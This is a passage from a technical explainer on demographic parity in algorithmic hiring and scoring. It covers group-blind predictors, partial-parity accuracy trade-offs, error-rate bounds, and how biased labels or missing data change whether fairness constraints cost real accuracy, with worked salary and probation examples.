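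Ordinary features can play the same role as hair length in the hiring model. A second test used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the blind method tended to reject applicants whose records looked male and admit those whose records looked female. Of the 43 people it newly rejected, five were women.

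Some of the clues came from applicants' interests. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the method helped people in fields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, and hurt those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. A woman applying to study machine learning would therefore be at a disadvantage, and the method might discourage women from entering the fields with the fewest women.

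Group-specific cut-offs avoid these reversals. Lipton and colleagues prove that they are also at least as accurate as any blind rule with the same selection rate in each group. On the admissions data, the blind method could raise the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Group-specific cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. Part of the difference comes from approximations in this blind method, but the theorem covers every blind method.

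### The best group-blind predictor

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, work out what the most accurate blind predictor looks like when there are two groups. Without parity, it would be η(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among everyone with the same features. With parity, the best prediction also depends on how strongly the features indicate each group, which they measure with a quantity proportional to

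Δ(x) = P(S = A | X = x)/p_A − P(S = B | X = x)/p_B

This is zero if people with those features are as likely to come from A as people in the population overall. It is positive if they are more likely to come from A and negative if they are less likely.

Suppose A and B are the same size, and a CV shows only whether an applicant has long or short experience and whether they play chess or tennis. The market pays $60,000 for long experience and $40,000 for short, and the hobby doesn't affect pay. But 80% of A have long experience and 80% play chess, while in B both figures are 20%.

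| Experience and hobby | Share of A | Share of B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, chess | 64% | 4% | 60 | 50 |
| Long, tennis | 16% | 16% | 60 | 60 |
| Short, chess | 16% | 16% | 40 | 40 |
| Short, tennis | 4% | 64% | 40 | 50 |

Afterwards, 68% of each group have a prediction of 50, 16% have 60 and 16% have 40, so the predictor satisfies parity. No other predictor based on these CVs satisfies parity with less error. Experienced chess players are far more common in A, and the only way to offset this is to give them the same score as inexperienced tennis players, who are equally overrepresented in B. Predictions don't change where Δ is zero.

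The hobby is now worth $10,000 to an experienced applicant, although the market ignores it. The 4% of B with long experience who play chess lose $10,000 because they look like members of A. The 4% of A with short experience who play tennis gain $10,000. If experienced chess players had slightly more experience than experienced tennis players, and the market therefore paid them $62,000, the best blind predictor would give them $51,000 and still give the tennis players $60,000. In the original example, the best blind predictor has an extra risk of 68, while a group-aware projection with a lottery for ties would have an extra risk of 60 and would ignore the hobby.

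With more varied features, the solution is again a barycenter, but the cost of moving someone from η(x) to a new prediction y is now

(η(x) − y)² / |Δ(x)|

Dividing by |Δ(x)| favours moving people whose features strongly indicate a group. Suppose 9 of 10 people with a certain CV come from A. Moving all ten shifts a surplus of eight people from A. If only 6 of the 10 came from A, the surplus would be two, and the firm would have to move four times as many people for the same effect. The best predictor therefore matches people who look like A with people who look like B and gives them a common score, which is closer to the original score of whoever's group is harder to predict. For example, if someone with a score of 60 and a Δ of 1.6 is matched with someone with a score of 40 and a Δ of −0.4, both get 44.

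When the features include the group, Δ takes only two values and the solution reduces to the closed formula. Otherwise people differ in both their score and their Δ, so no single ranking determines the matches. Divol and Gaucher prove that a unique best predictor exists under mild conditions, but it has no closed formula.

They also prove that if η(x) violates parity and people with any given features could belong to either group, then any blind predictor that satisfies parity must tie some people in the same group or reverse their order by η. If a blind predictor f always gave a higher score to the person with the higher η in the same group, one could recover η from f. If f also had the same distribution in both groups, then so would η, which contradicts the assumption that η violates parity. Ties alone can be enough to satisfy parity, as when everyone gets the same prediction, but the most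 accurate predictor will often reverse people as well.

### Blind scores and changing cut-offs

If the group is known, one projected score gives the best yes-or-no decisions at every cut-off. Without the group, this may fail. The best blind classifier for a cut-off y selects everyone with

η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x)

where κ is a number that makes the two groups' selection rates equal. Since κ can change with y, lowering the cut-off may change the order in which the classifier favors people.

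Suppose a firm knows only what its 60 applicants studied and uses this to estimate each applicant's chance of passing probation. The cut-off for hiring depends on how much a failed hire costs.

| Field | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Chance of passing | Selected at a cut-off of 0.58 | Selected at a cut-off of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Economics | 13 | 7 | 0.55 | No | Yes |
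| Biology | 2 | 8 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Geography | 7 | 13 | 0.30 | No | No |

At a cut-off of 0.58, only engineers and biologists qualify, and selecting all of them gives ten people from each group. At 0.44, economists qualify too, but selecting everyone in all three fields would give 23 people from A and only 17 from B. The firm can restore the balance by rejecting either the 10 engineers or the 20 economists, since each field has six more applicants from A than from B. It loses less by rejecting the engineers. With κ at 0.15, the effective cut-off is 0.62 for engineers and 0.53 for economists.

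So the engineers are hired when the cut-off is high but not when it is lower, although they are more likely to pass than the economists. No single score can produce both sets of decisions, because anyone who scores above 0.58 also scores above 0.44. Divol and Gaucher call a problem nested if everyone selected at a high cut-off is also selected at every lower one. They prove that, under mild conditions, the best blind score gives the best decisions at every cut-off if and only if the problem is nested. In that case, a person's score is the highest cut-off at which the classifier selects them. Problems in which the features reveal the group are always nested.

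A firm that uses a blind score for several purposes, such as shortlisting and final selection, may therefore need a separate classifier for each. Applicants could find the results very hard to understand.

### Estimating a group-blind predictor

The lack of a closed formula makes estimation harder. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) addresses this by restricting predictions to a finite grid of values and selecting among them randomly. Parity then only requires each value to have the same average probability in every group. These conditions are linear and work for more than two groups.

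The method starts with two models trained on labeled data. One estimates η(x), and the other estimates the probability that someone with features x belongs to each group. For each grid value v, the probability of predicting v is proportional to

exp( β [ b_v(x) − (η(x) − v)² ] )

where β is a large number that keeps the randomness small, and b_v(x) is a bonus for the value v that depends on the person's estimated group probabilities. At first all the bonuses are zero, and the most likely prediction is the grid value closest to η(x). The algorithm then reads unlabeled records one at a time and adjusts the bonuses to reduce the violation of parity. It needs neither the outcomes nor the groups of the people in these records, and it does not have to store them.

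If both starting models were exact, the bounds on the parity violation and the extra risk would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of unlabeled records. Errors in the two models add to these bounds. If the second model links features to the wrong groups, the predictor can violate parity however many unlabeled records the firm has. By contrast, the parity guarantees of the plug-in algorithm for group-aware prediction hold for any model. The researchers tested the blind method on law school grades and community crime rates, using only linear and logistic regression for the starting models. Going through the unlabeled records several times improved the results, although their theory requires only one pass.

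### Open use or blindness

Lipton and colleagues argue for using the group openly when the aim is to reduce a disparity. Group-specific cut-offs are more accurate than blind methods, preserve the order within each group, and can be set so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. They are also easier to debate. Parity in the earlier probation example required a cut-off of 0.60 in A and 0.36 in B, and it is much easier to see what those numbers mean for an applicant than to interpret the penalty setting of a blind method. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that favoring one group can itself be a form of discrimination, and that the best cut-offs are hard to estimate from small or unrepresentative samples. Using the group also does not guarantee openness, since the GATB system hid its adjustments from the people it affected.

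There are reasons other than accuracy to favor a blind predictor. Many people believe that an employer should never treat an applicant differently because of race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. A blind predictor follows one clear version of this rule, because it gives two people with the same record the same prediction, or the same chances if it uses a lottery. It also works when a firm does not know an applicant's group, and it gives applicants no reason to misstate it. The National Academies committee worried that some people would claim minority status at the job office to get a higher percentile.

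However, a blind predictor that satisfies parity respects the rule only in this narrow sense. In the example with hobbies, it lowers the pay of experienced chess players because they probably belong to A. Someone who objects to judging people by their group has little reason to accept judging them by a guess about their group, especially as the guess is sometimes wrong. It would be more consistent with the rule to leave the predictions unadjusted, or to choose features and tests for reasons connected with the job, and accept the disparity that remains. If parity is morally required in a particular case and the law permits group-specific scores, using the group directly is more accurate and makes it clearer who gains and loses.

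## What demographic parity costs in accuracy

A firm can move the groups' predictions closer together without making them equal. This loses much less accuracy than full parity does, at least when the move is small.

### The price of partial parity

Chzhen and Schreuder measure how far a predictor g is from parity by the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the groups' score distributions to their barycenter:

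U(g) = min_ν Σ_s p_s W²(μ_s, ν)

Here μ_s is the distribution of g's predictions in group s, and U measures g's unfairness. For the best unconstrained predictor η, U equals the increase in risk from imposing full parity, so accuracy and unfairness are measured in the same units.

Suppose the firm is willing to keep a fraction α of the original unfairness. The most accurate predictor that does so is a mixture of η and its projection g*:

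g_α(x, s) = √α η(x, s) + (1 − √α) g*(x, s)

Its extra risk is (1 − √α)² U(η). The last column of the table gives this value for the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where full parity adds 21.84 to the risk.

| Unfairness kept (α) | Gap between groups kept (√α) | Share of the full price | Extra risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 75% | 87% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
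| 50% | 71% | 8.6% | 1.87 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 5.46 |
| 10% | 32% | 47% | 10.21 |
| 1% | 10% | 81% | 17.69 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 21.84 |

Removing half the unfairness causes less than a tenth of the accuracy loss of full parity, while removing the last 1% causes almost a fifth of it. The first loss is small partly because U is a squared distance, so halving it still leaves 71% of the gap between the groups at each rank. To halve the gap itself, the firm has to accept a quarter of the full loss.

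With α at 1/4, the average scores in the example go from 50 and 40 to 48.5 and 43.5. This may still be a long way from equal treatment in practice:

| Predictor | Selected from A at a cut-off of 50 | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 11% | 0.21 |
| A quarter of the unfairness kept | 44% | 23% | 0.52 |
| Full parity | 37% | 37% | 1 |

To pass the four-fifths rule at this cut-off, the firm would have to reduce α to about 3.5%. Accuracy would then fall by about two thirds as much as under exact parity. A firm that mainly wants to pass a test on selection rates may therefore avoid much less of the accuracy loss than the trade-off curve suggests.

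Like the projection, the mixtures keep people in the same order within each group and leave the overall average unchanged. The firm can draw the whole curve before it chooses α, since the only unknown is U(η).

### Why the curve has this shape

We can think of each group's score distribution as a point and the Wasserstein distance as the distance between points. The barycenter is the groups' common center. Let D be the groups' root-mean-square distance from the barycenter, weighted by population share, so that D² = U(η). Full parity moves every group to the barycenter.

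If each group covers only a fraction 1 − √α of its path, the center stays where it was and the remaining distance is √α D, so the unfairness is αD². The groups have moved (1 − √α)D, so the extra risk is (1 − √α)²D². At rank 0.6 in the salary table, for example, the predictions are 60 and 42, and their center is 54. Moving each prediction halfway to the center gives 57 and 48. The gap falls from 18 to 9, and each squared move is a quarter of what full parity requires.

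No other movement does better. Suppose the groups move a root-mean-square distance M to any new positions, which may have a different center, and end up at most √α D from it. Going from the old positions to the new center by way of the new positions covers at most M + √α D. But no common point is closer to the old positions than the old center, which is D away. Hence

M ≥ D − √α D = (1 − √α)D

The lowest possible extra risk is M squared. Chzhen and Schreuder prove this for points in very general spaces and then apply the result to score distributions.

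Penalizing unfairness instead of limiting it, by minimizing extra risk plus λ times U, gives the same family of predictors, with α = 1/(1 + λ)². When λ = 1, a unit of unfairness counts as much as a unit of extra risk, and a quarter of the unfairness remains.

### Other measures of unfairness

The price curve depends on this particular measure. Wang and colleagues limit the distance between the groups' predictions in three different ways and work out the best predictor for each, assuming two groups and squared error. The salary table has gaps of 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 between the groups. Halving each measure gives:

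| Measure | Remaining gaps, lowest to highest rank | Raises in group B | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 6 at every rank | 18 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 6, 7.5, 9, 10.5, 12 | From 4 to 8 | 19 |
| Largest gap | 12 at every rank | From 0 to 8 | 12 |

Limits on the average gap, the root-mean-square gap and the largest gap could all be described as "halving the disparity", but they help different people. A limit on the average gap reduces every gap by the same amount, and would completely close any gap smaller than that amount. A limit on the root-mean-square gap shrinks all gaps by the same proportion, as in the trade-off curve. A limit on the largest gap reduces only the gaps that exceed it, so here the lowest-paid applicants in B get no adjustment.

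Total variation is the share of one group whose scores would have to change for the two groups' score distributions to match, however large or small the changes. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that a penalty on total variation pairs people from the two groups and gives a pair the same score if the loss of accuracy is small enough, and otherwise leaves both scores unchanged.

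In the salary table, total variation starts at its maximum of 1 because no score occurs in both groups. The firm could pair 40 in A with 42 in B, 50 with 49, and 60 with 56, and give each pair a common score. This would reduce total variation to 0.4 at an extra risk of only 0.93, compared with 76 for full parity. But people with scores of 70 and 80 in A and 28 and 35 in B would keep them, and the gap in average pay would fall only from 18 to 17.4. An auditor who relied on total variation would record a 60% improvement, although pay in B would hardly change.

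Chzhen and Schreuder similarly criticize total variation and the largest gap between distribution functions because neither depends on scale. If a firm multiplied every salary by ten, the pay gap would be ten times as large and U a hundred times as large, but neither of these measures would change. They also prefer a relative target because α is easy to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues set an absolute limit, such as $5,000. Only the absolute limit guarantees that the remaining gap is small, since a quarter of a very large unfairness may still be large.

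Partial parity is also possible when the predictor may not use the group. An earlier example paired someone who scored 60 and whose features strongly indicated group A with someone who scored 40 and whose features weakly indicated group B. Full parity gave both a score of 44. If Generali Lince and colleagues' method pairs the same two people under a Wasserstein penalty with a weight of 1, their scores become about 49.3 and 42.7.

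### What more data cannot remove

All these prices assume that the firm knows η. When it has to learn η from data, there are two sources of error. Let E(n) again be the best worst-case squared error of ordinary regression with n people. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably keeps no more than a fraction α of the unfairness must, in the worst case, have an extra risk of at least

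max{ E(n), (1 − √α)² U(η) }

The first term is ordinary estimation error, which shrinks as the firm collects data, while the second is the error added by requiring parity, which stays the same. Fukuchi bounds the distance from g* rather than from η, so the bounded error can shrink to zero.

Chzhen and Schreuder also show that a method can match this bound, up to constant factors, in a simple linear model where each group's outcomes are shifted by a fixed amount. Suppose the model has 18 features and two groups, with shares of 70% and 30% and outcomes 10 points apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. Ignoring constants, the learning error is 8,000/n, which is 20 with 400 people and 0.2 with 40,000. Keeping a quarter of the unfairness costs 5.25 in both cases. So at 400 people the firm would gain most from more data, and at 40,000 it could only reduce its error much by accepting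 more disparity. (The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at least 49,000, so the theorem is no help in planning a sample size.)

The method has to aim for a smaller gap than the target allows, because the firm also has to estimate the original unfairness. If the uncertainty is a fifth of the measured gap, a firm that wants to keep half the gap should keep only 40% of it. If the uncertainty is as large as the measured gap, the method removes the whole gap, even though the evidence of a disparity is weak. This is because the target is a fraction of the original unfairness, so if the true unfairness may be close to zero, the gap the target allows may be too.

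### Error rates when base rates differ

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if any yes-or-no classifier selects the same share of two groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and the firm selects a share q of each. If q is 50%, at least 10% of A must be qualified people whom the firm rejects, and at least 20% of B must be unqualified people whom it selects. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate, so

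error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − q| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.3

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 15% or more. This is true even if the firm knows exactly who is qualified, in which case it can choose how to divide the errors:

| Share selected from each group | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall, if A has two thirds of applicants | Overall, if A has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
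| 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 27% |

A firm that looks only at overall accuracy will choose the first row, and if B is small, parity will seem to reduce accuracy very little. Yet the firm is wrong about almost a third of B. It selects unqualified applicants from B and rejects nobody who is qualified. Being selected by mistake may benefit a job applicant, but not someone who gets a loan and can't repay it.

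The bound applies to total errors, not to the errors that parity adds. In the earlier probation example, the base rates are about 61% and 35%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 25 points under parity. The model is not very accurate, so they already add up to 62 points without parity, and parity raises this to about 70. The bound holds but is of almost no use to the firm here. It is most informative when a model is nearly perfect, and it assumes that the records of who is qualified are correct.

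If the firm requires only approximate parity, the minimum falls by the difference in selection rates that it allows. For example, selecting 60% of A and 48% of B just meets the four-fifths rule and lowers the minimum from 30 points to 18.

### The same limit for scores

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the result to numerical predictions. If a predictor satisfies parity, the groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes, which is 60 − 42 = 18 in the salary example. Their mean squared errors add up to at least half the square of that difference, or 162. More generally, the groups' errors add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions, provided the error and the distance use the same exponent (1 for average absolute error, 2 for root mean squared error).

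The proof uses the triangle inequality, as with the price curve. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so the distance from the outcomes in A to the predictions plus the distance from the predictions to the outcomes in B is at least the distance between the outcomes in A and B. If every applicant's market salary equals the original prediction, the projection reaches the limit, with an average absolute error of 6 in A and 12 in B.

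For the whole population, Zhao's lower bound on the average absolute error is the smaller group's share times the distance. With B at one third of the applicants, the error must be at least 6. If B were only a tenth, the bound would be 1.8, even though the firm might have moved B's members by 18 on average. Zhao therefore recommends judging models by the plain average of the groups' errors, which gives a small group as much weight as a large one.

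The accuracy lost to parity can be larger or smaller when the predictor may use the group. Zhao also argues that it is larger, because knowing the group improves the unconstrained predictor, while under parity both kinds of predictor have the same options. But a group-aware predictor has more options under parity too, since it can do everything a blind one can and more. In the earlier example with hobbies, the group adds nothing to the unconstrained predictor, and the loss is 60 with the group and 68 without it. Zhao's claim can hold when the features have the same distribution in both groups. Every blind predictor then satisfies parity already and loses nothing, but a group-aware predictor that had used a real difference between the groups would have to give it up.

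In practice, moving closer to demographic parity can reduce accuracy very little. Zhao trained a neural network on law school data with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal features. The largest gap between the groups' distribution functions fell from 0.30 to 0.05 on average over five runs, while the overall error rose from 0.034 to 0.035. A weaker penalty even lowered the error to 0.030, probably because the training method also reduced overfitting. But the final gap varied widely between runs, so a single run could have ended much further from parity.

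### Parity only at the top

Another way to preserve accuracy is to require parity only in the range of scores that matters for the decision. A hospital might use a risk score to decide which patients need intensive monitoring, and ignore differences between scores too low to trigger it. Le Nhat and colleagues propose a criterion for such cases. The same share of each group must score above a chosen threshold, and the groups' score distributions must match above that threshold.

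If the firm fixes that share in advance, the best predictor is easy to describe. People whose rank puts them in the top share get the usual weighted average of the groups' scores at their rank, raised to just above the threshold if necessary. Everyone else keeps their original score, or gets the threshold if their score was higher. With a threshold of 60 and a top share of two fifths, the salary table becomes:

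| Rank within the group | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 49 | 63 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 56 | 72 | 72 |

The firm adjusts only 40% of the scores, but this raises the risk by 45.2, which is 59% of the increase under full parity. The increase is disproportionate because the gaps are largest at the top.

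The adjustment also widens some gaps between applicants in the same group. Two applicants in B with original predictions of 42 and 49 were 7 apart and are now 21 apart. Le Nhat and colleagues see the same pattern in simulated data, where one group has a hole in its distribution just below the threshold and the other has a cluster just above it. The wider gap does little harm if the score only decides who gets an interview, but if the score also sets pay, the applicant with 42 has good reason to complain.

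The firm can instead let the algorithm choose the top share that minimizes the error. In the salary table it would choose one fifth, which lowers the extra risk to 38.9. It does this partly by lowering predictions of 70 in A to 60, so that fewer predictions in B have to be raised. A hospital using this version could classify equal shares of every group as high-risk but too few patients overall. When places are limited or patients' safety depends on the number above the threshold, it is better to fix the share first.

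Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method on law school grades, community crime rates and Californian house prices. As they lowered the threshold, both the error and the overall disparity moved gradually from the original model's levels to those under full parity. The method is therefore a second way to choose a compromise between the two. It suits a firm that can say which scores lead to decisions and is confident that nobody will use the others.

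### Choosing the trade-off after training

A firm may want to change α later, for example when regulations change. For predicted salaries, it can do this without retraining. Every partial predictor is a mixture of the original score and the projected one, so the firm can store both and mix them in any proportion.

For yes-or-no decisions, the firm can adjust the groups' cut-offs. If A is the group with the higher selection rate, the most accurate classifier for a given difference in selection rates uses a cut-off of 1/2 + t/(2p_A) in A and 1/2 − t/(2p_B) in B, where a larger t brings the rates closer together. In the probation example, this gives:

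| t | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% | 20% | 69.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 60% | 40% | 68.5% |
| 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 60% | 60% | 66.6% |

As with scores, the first half of the gap is much cheaper to close than the second.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to improve the accuracy available at each setting by preparing the model for this adjustment. They start from what a firm gains when it relaxes exact parity. In the table, relaxing equal rates to a 20-point difference changes the decision only for applicants in B with a 36% chance of passing. Rejecting them is right 64% of the time and selecting them 36%, so each switch from selection to rejection gains 0.28 correct decisions on average. Decisions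 change first for people close to the cut-off for exact parity, and those changes gain the most. A small relaxation therefore recovers more accuracy when more people are near that cut-off.

Their method therefore trains the model's internal features both to predict well and to move scores towards the exact-parity cut-offs. The firm can then set any tolerance by searching for t, which takes far less computing than retraining. Sakata and Fukuchi tested the method on two sets of face images, census income records and COMPAS data, with ten tolerances each. To compare methods, they measured the area of the accuracy and disparity combinations that each method matched or beat. On one of the image sets, the new method scored 0.82 and ordinary cut-off adjustment 0.73. On the income data, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, a difference well within the variation between runs. A method that has to be retrained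 for every tolerance scored higher than the new method on two of the four data sets, though it also produced some poor combinations. So far the new method handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes.

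## Whether the measured loss of accuracy is a real loss

The theorems on the loss of accuracy under parity compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may not be what the firm wants to predict. A supervisor may underrate some employees, and police records show arrests, not crimes. In such cases, parity can raise the error on a test set and still bring the predictions closer to the truth.

### When the records understate one group

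Suppose a firm predicts applicants' job performance from supervisors' past ratings, and 70% of the applicants are in group A and 30% in group B. True performance averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, but supervisors rate everyone in B 10 points too low. For simplicity, assume the model reproduces the ratings exactly, so its predictions average 50 in A and 40 in B.

Projection to parity lowers every score in A by 3 and raises every score in B by 7, so both groups average 47. The mean squared error against the ratings rises from 0 to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21, but the error against true performance falls from 30 to 9, because every score is now 3 points too low.

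The error does not reach 0 because the projection weights both groups' ratings equally. If a firm knew that supervisors had underrated only B, it could put all the weight on A's distribution, which would raise B's scores by 10 and leave A's unchanged.

| Predictor | Error against the ratings | True error if B's ratings are 10 too low | True error if the ratings are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 30 | 0 |
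| Projection | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| B raised by 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Often only part of a recorded gap is false. Let d be the recorded gap between the groups' averages and b the part of it that comes from underrating B. The projection then changes the true error by

p_A p_B d(d − 2b)

This is negative when b is more than half of d. So if the recorded gap is 10, the projection improves true accuracy when supervisors underrated B by more than 5 points, whatever the groups' sizes. The same formula holds if they overrated A instead.

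Partial parity can have a lower true error than either the original predictor or full parity. Among the mixtures of the original and projected scores, the one with the lowest true error closes a fraction b/d of the gap, which is the share of the gap that is false. If 4 points of a 10-point gap are false, closing 40% of the gap gives a true error of 1.44, compared with 4.8 for the original predictor and 9 for full parity.

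### Wrong labels

Real data sets rarely contain both the biased outcome and the true one, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data that had both. The true yes-or-no label was independent of the group, and random errors then produced a second, biased label. The researchers trained classifiers on the biased labels, some with a penalty or weights that pushed the groups' selection rates closer together, and tested the classifiers against both sets of labels.

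The classifiers with more equal selection rates sometimes had lower F1 scores than an ordinary classifier when scored against the biased labels, but they had higher scores against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. The researchers also added artificial errors to the COMPAS data, treating the recorded reoffending as the truth. When they left the real difference between the groups in place, parity reduced accuracy if the added bias was small and improved it only once the bias was large enough. The formula for a partly false gap predicts this pattern.

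A small example shows how a constraint can help. Half of each group is qualified, and the CVs show who is qualified. Managers wrongly label 60% of the qualified people in B as unqualified. Since most of B's qualified people now have a negative label, an ordinary classifier rejects all of B. Its decisions differ from the labels for only 6% of applicants but are wrong for 15%. Under demographic parity, rejecting all of B would mean rejecting all of A too, which would cause many more errors. The best option is to select the qualified half of each group. The classifier's decisions then differ from the labels for 9% of applicants, but they are all correct.

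Favier, Calders and colleagues explain why this works in *How to be fair?* (2024). Labeling errors that depend only on a person's group and true label leave the features unchanged. A predictor that gives both groups equal average scores in reality therefore does the same in the biased data, so the constraint doesn't rule it out.

Such errors also preserve the order of people's expected outcomes within each group, unless they are so common that a positive label becomes a sign of a negative outcome. The projection relies on this order. But if supervisors underrate only the women who have children, a mother may rank below a less able woman without children, and the projection will keep her there. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about errors is a simplification.

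### Missing people

Parity is much less reliable when the labels are right but some people are missing. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example in which half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in B never enter the data. As a result, only a third of the recorded members of B are qualified. A perfect classifier selects half of A and a third of B in these data, so it violates parity.

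If the firm restores parity by selecting half of the recorded members of B, it has to accept a quarter of the unqualified ones. In the full applicant pool, the same rule selects 62.5% of B and only 50% of A. Wick and colleagues found in simulations that classifiers that enforced parity on a skewed training set overcorrected in this way and favored the disadvantaged group. A version that enforced parity on unlabeled data from the whole population kept selection rates nearly equal. The plug-in algorithm for the projection can avoid the problem in the same way if its unlabeled samples come from the full applicant pool.

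Blum and Stangl recommend equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates. In the example, a perfect classifier selects every qualified person in the data, so its true positive rates are equal however many people are missing. Blum and Stangl prove that this criterion can recover the best classifier from data with both missing people and wrong labels. If B is at most a third of the population and fewer than a quarter of true outcomes differ from the best classifier's predictions, it does so under any amount of bias that leaves some positive cases in B. The proof assumes that the groups have equal base rates and equally noisy outcomes. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the approach to other constraints, types of bias and data.

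Blum and Stangl also write that demographic parity fails when labels are wrong but no one is missing from the data. This appears to be a mistake, because wrong labels don't change how many people the best classifier selects. In their model, the condition under which equal opportunity recovers that classifier is also enough for demographic parity to recover it.

### Less informative features

Parity can also reduce true accuracy when the records are correct and the groups have the same outcomes. Suppose performance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but CVs predict it better in A, with a correlation of 0.9, than in B, with a correlation of 0.5. The best predictions then have a standard deviation of 9 in A and 5 in B. Matching these distributions adds 0.21 × 4², or 3.36, to the true error. Better information about B would reduce this added error.

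In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity to this kind of difference. Past inequality makes the features of the disadvantaged group noisier, so its positive and negative cases are harder to tell apart. They derive a condition under which collecting more features reduces the trade-off.

They also prove that for any classifier that meets the criterion but is less accurate than it could be on the given data, some ideal data exist on which it is both fair and optimally accurate. Because such ideal data always exist, their existence is no evidence that the loss in a particular case is unreal. To show that, one would also have to show that the ideal data resemble the actual world.

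### What the records can rule out

In the example with supervisors' ratings, the data look the same whether B performs worse or supervisors underrate it. No statistical test on the ratings, features and groups can separate these explanations. Favier and colleagues show, however, that data can sometimes exclude a particular combination of assumptions. One of their invented data sets has these success rates:

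| Degree | Men recorded as successful | Women recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If the sample is representative, labeling errors that depend only on sex and true success cannot explain the whole gap between men's and women's success rates. Such errors among men would have left some men with doctorates recorded as failures, or some with bachelor's degrees recorded as successes. The sample contains neither, so the men's true rate must be 71%. Among women, errors could have hidden some successes, but correcting for them raises the rate to at most 41%.

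The data fit another explanation exactly. At every degree level, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if equally qualified men and women did equally well but a third of successful women were recorded as failures. The women's true rate would then be 41%, and the remaining gap would exist because fewer women hold higher degrees. In that case, full parity would correct the labeling bias but go well beyond that by also removing the gap due to degrees.

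Even when the data are compatible with equal success rates, they may not narrow down the common rate much. In the paper's other example, it could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Settling the matter therefore requires other evidence, such as experiments in which employers judge identical CVs, or a more direct measure of the outcome.

### Property taxes

Several field studies report that fairness constraints reduce accuracy little or not at all, but many of them use criteria other than demographic parity. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They chose people so that each program reached a similar share of those in need in every group, a criterion called equal opportunity. They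 found that this substantially reduced disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion even further from parity. US counties tax homes on their estimated market value. The estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. The researchers used data on 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 to measure this regressivity and the average percentage error.

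They did not impose any fairness constraint. Instead, they gave the models more information and looked at what happened to both measures:

| Information added | Counties studied | Significant change in both measures | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Census data on the neighborhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

A model with little information predicts values close to the county average, so its estimates are regressive. More information spreads the estimates out, which usually both improves accuracy and reduces regressivity. But in Cook County, Illinois, owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments much more often than owners of cheap ones, and successful appeals can make assessments more accurate on average while making the tax more regressive.

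A perfect prediction of sale prices is also perfectly fair by this criterion, but it would violate demographic parity wherever one group owns cheaper homes. Using the census data lowered the average assessment in neighborhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black and tended to raise it elsewhere. Because these neighborhoods also tend to have cheaper homes, the change probably widened the gap in predicted values. Demographic parity would have required narrowing that gap, which would have raised taxes on many of the people the reform is supposed to help.

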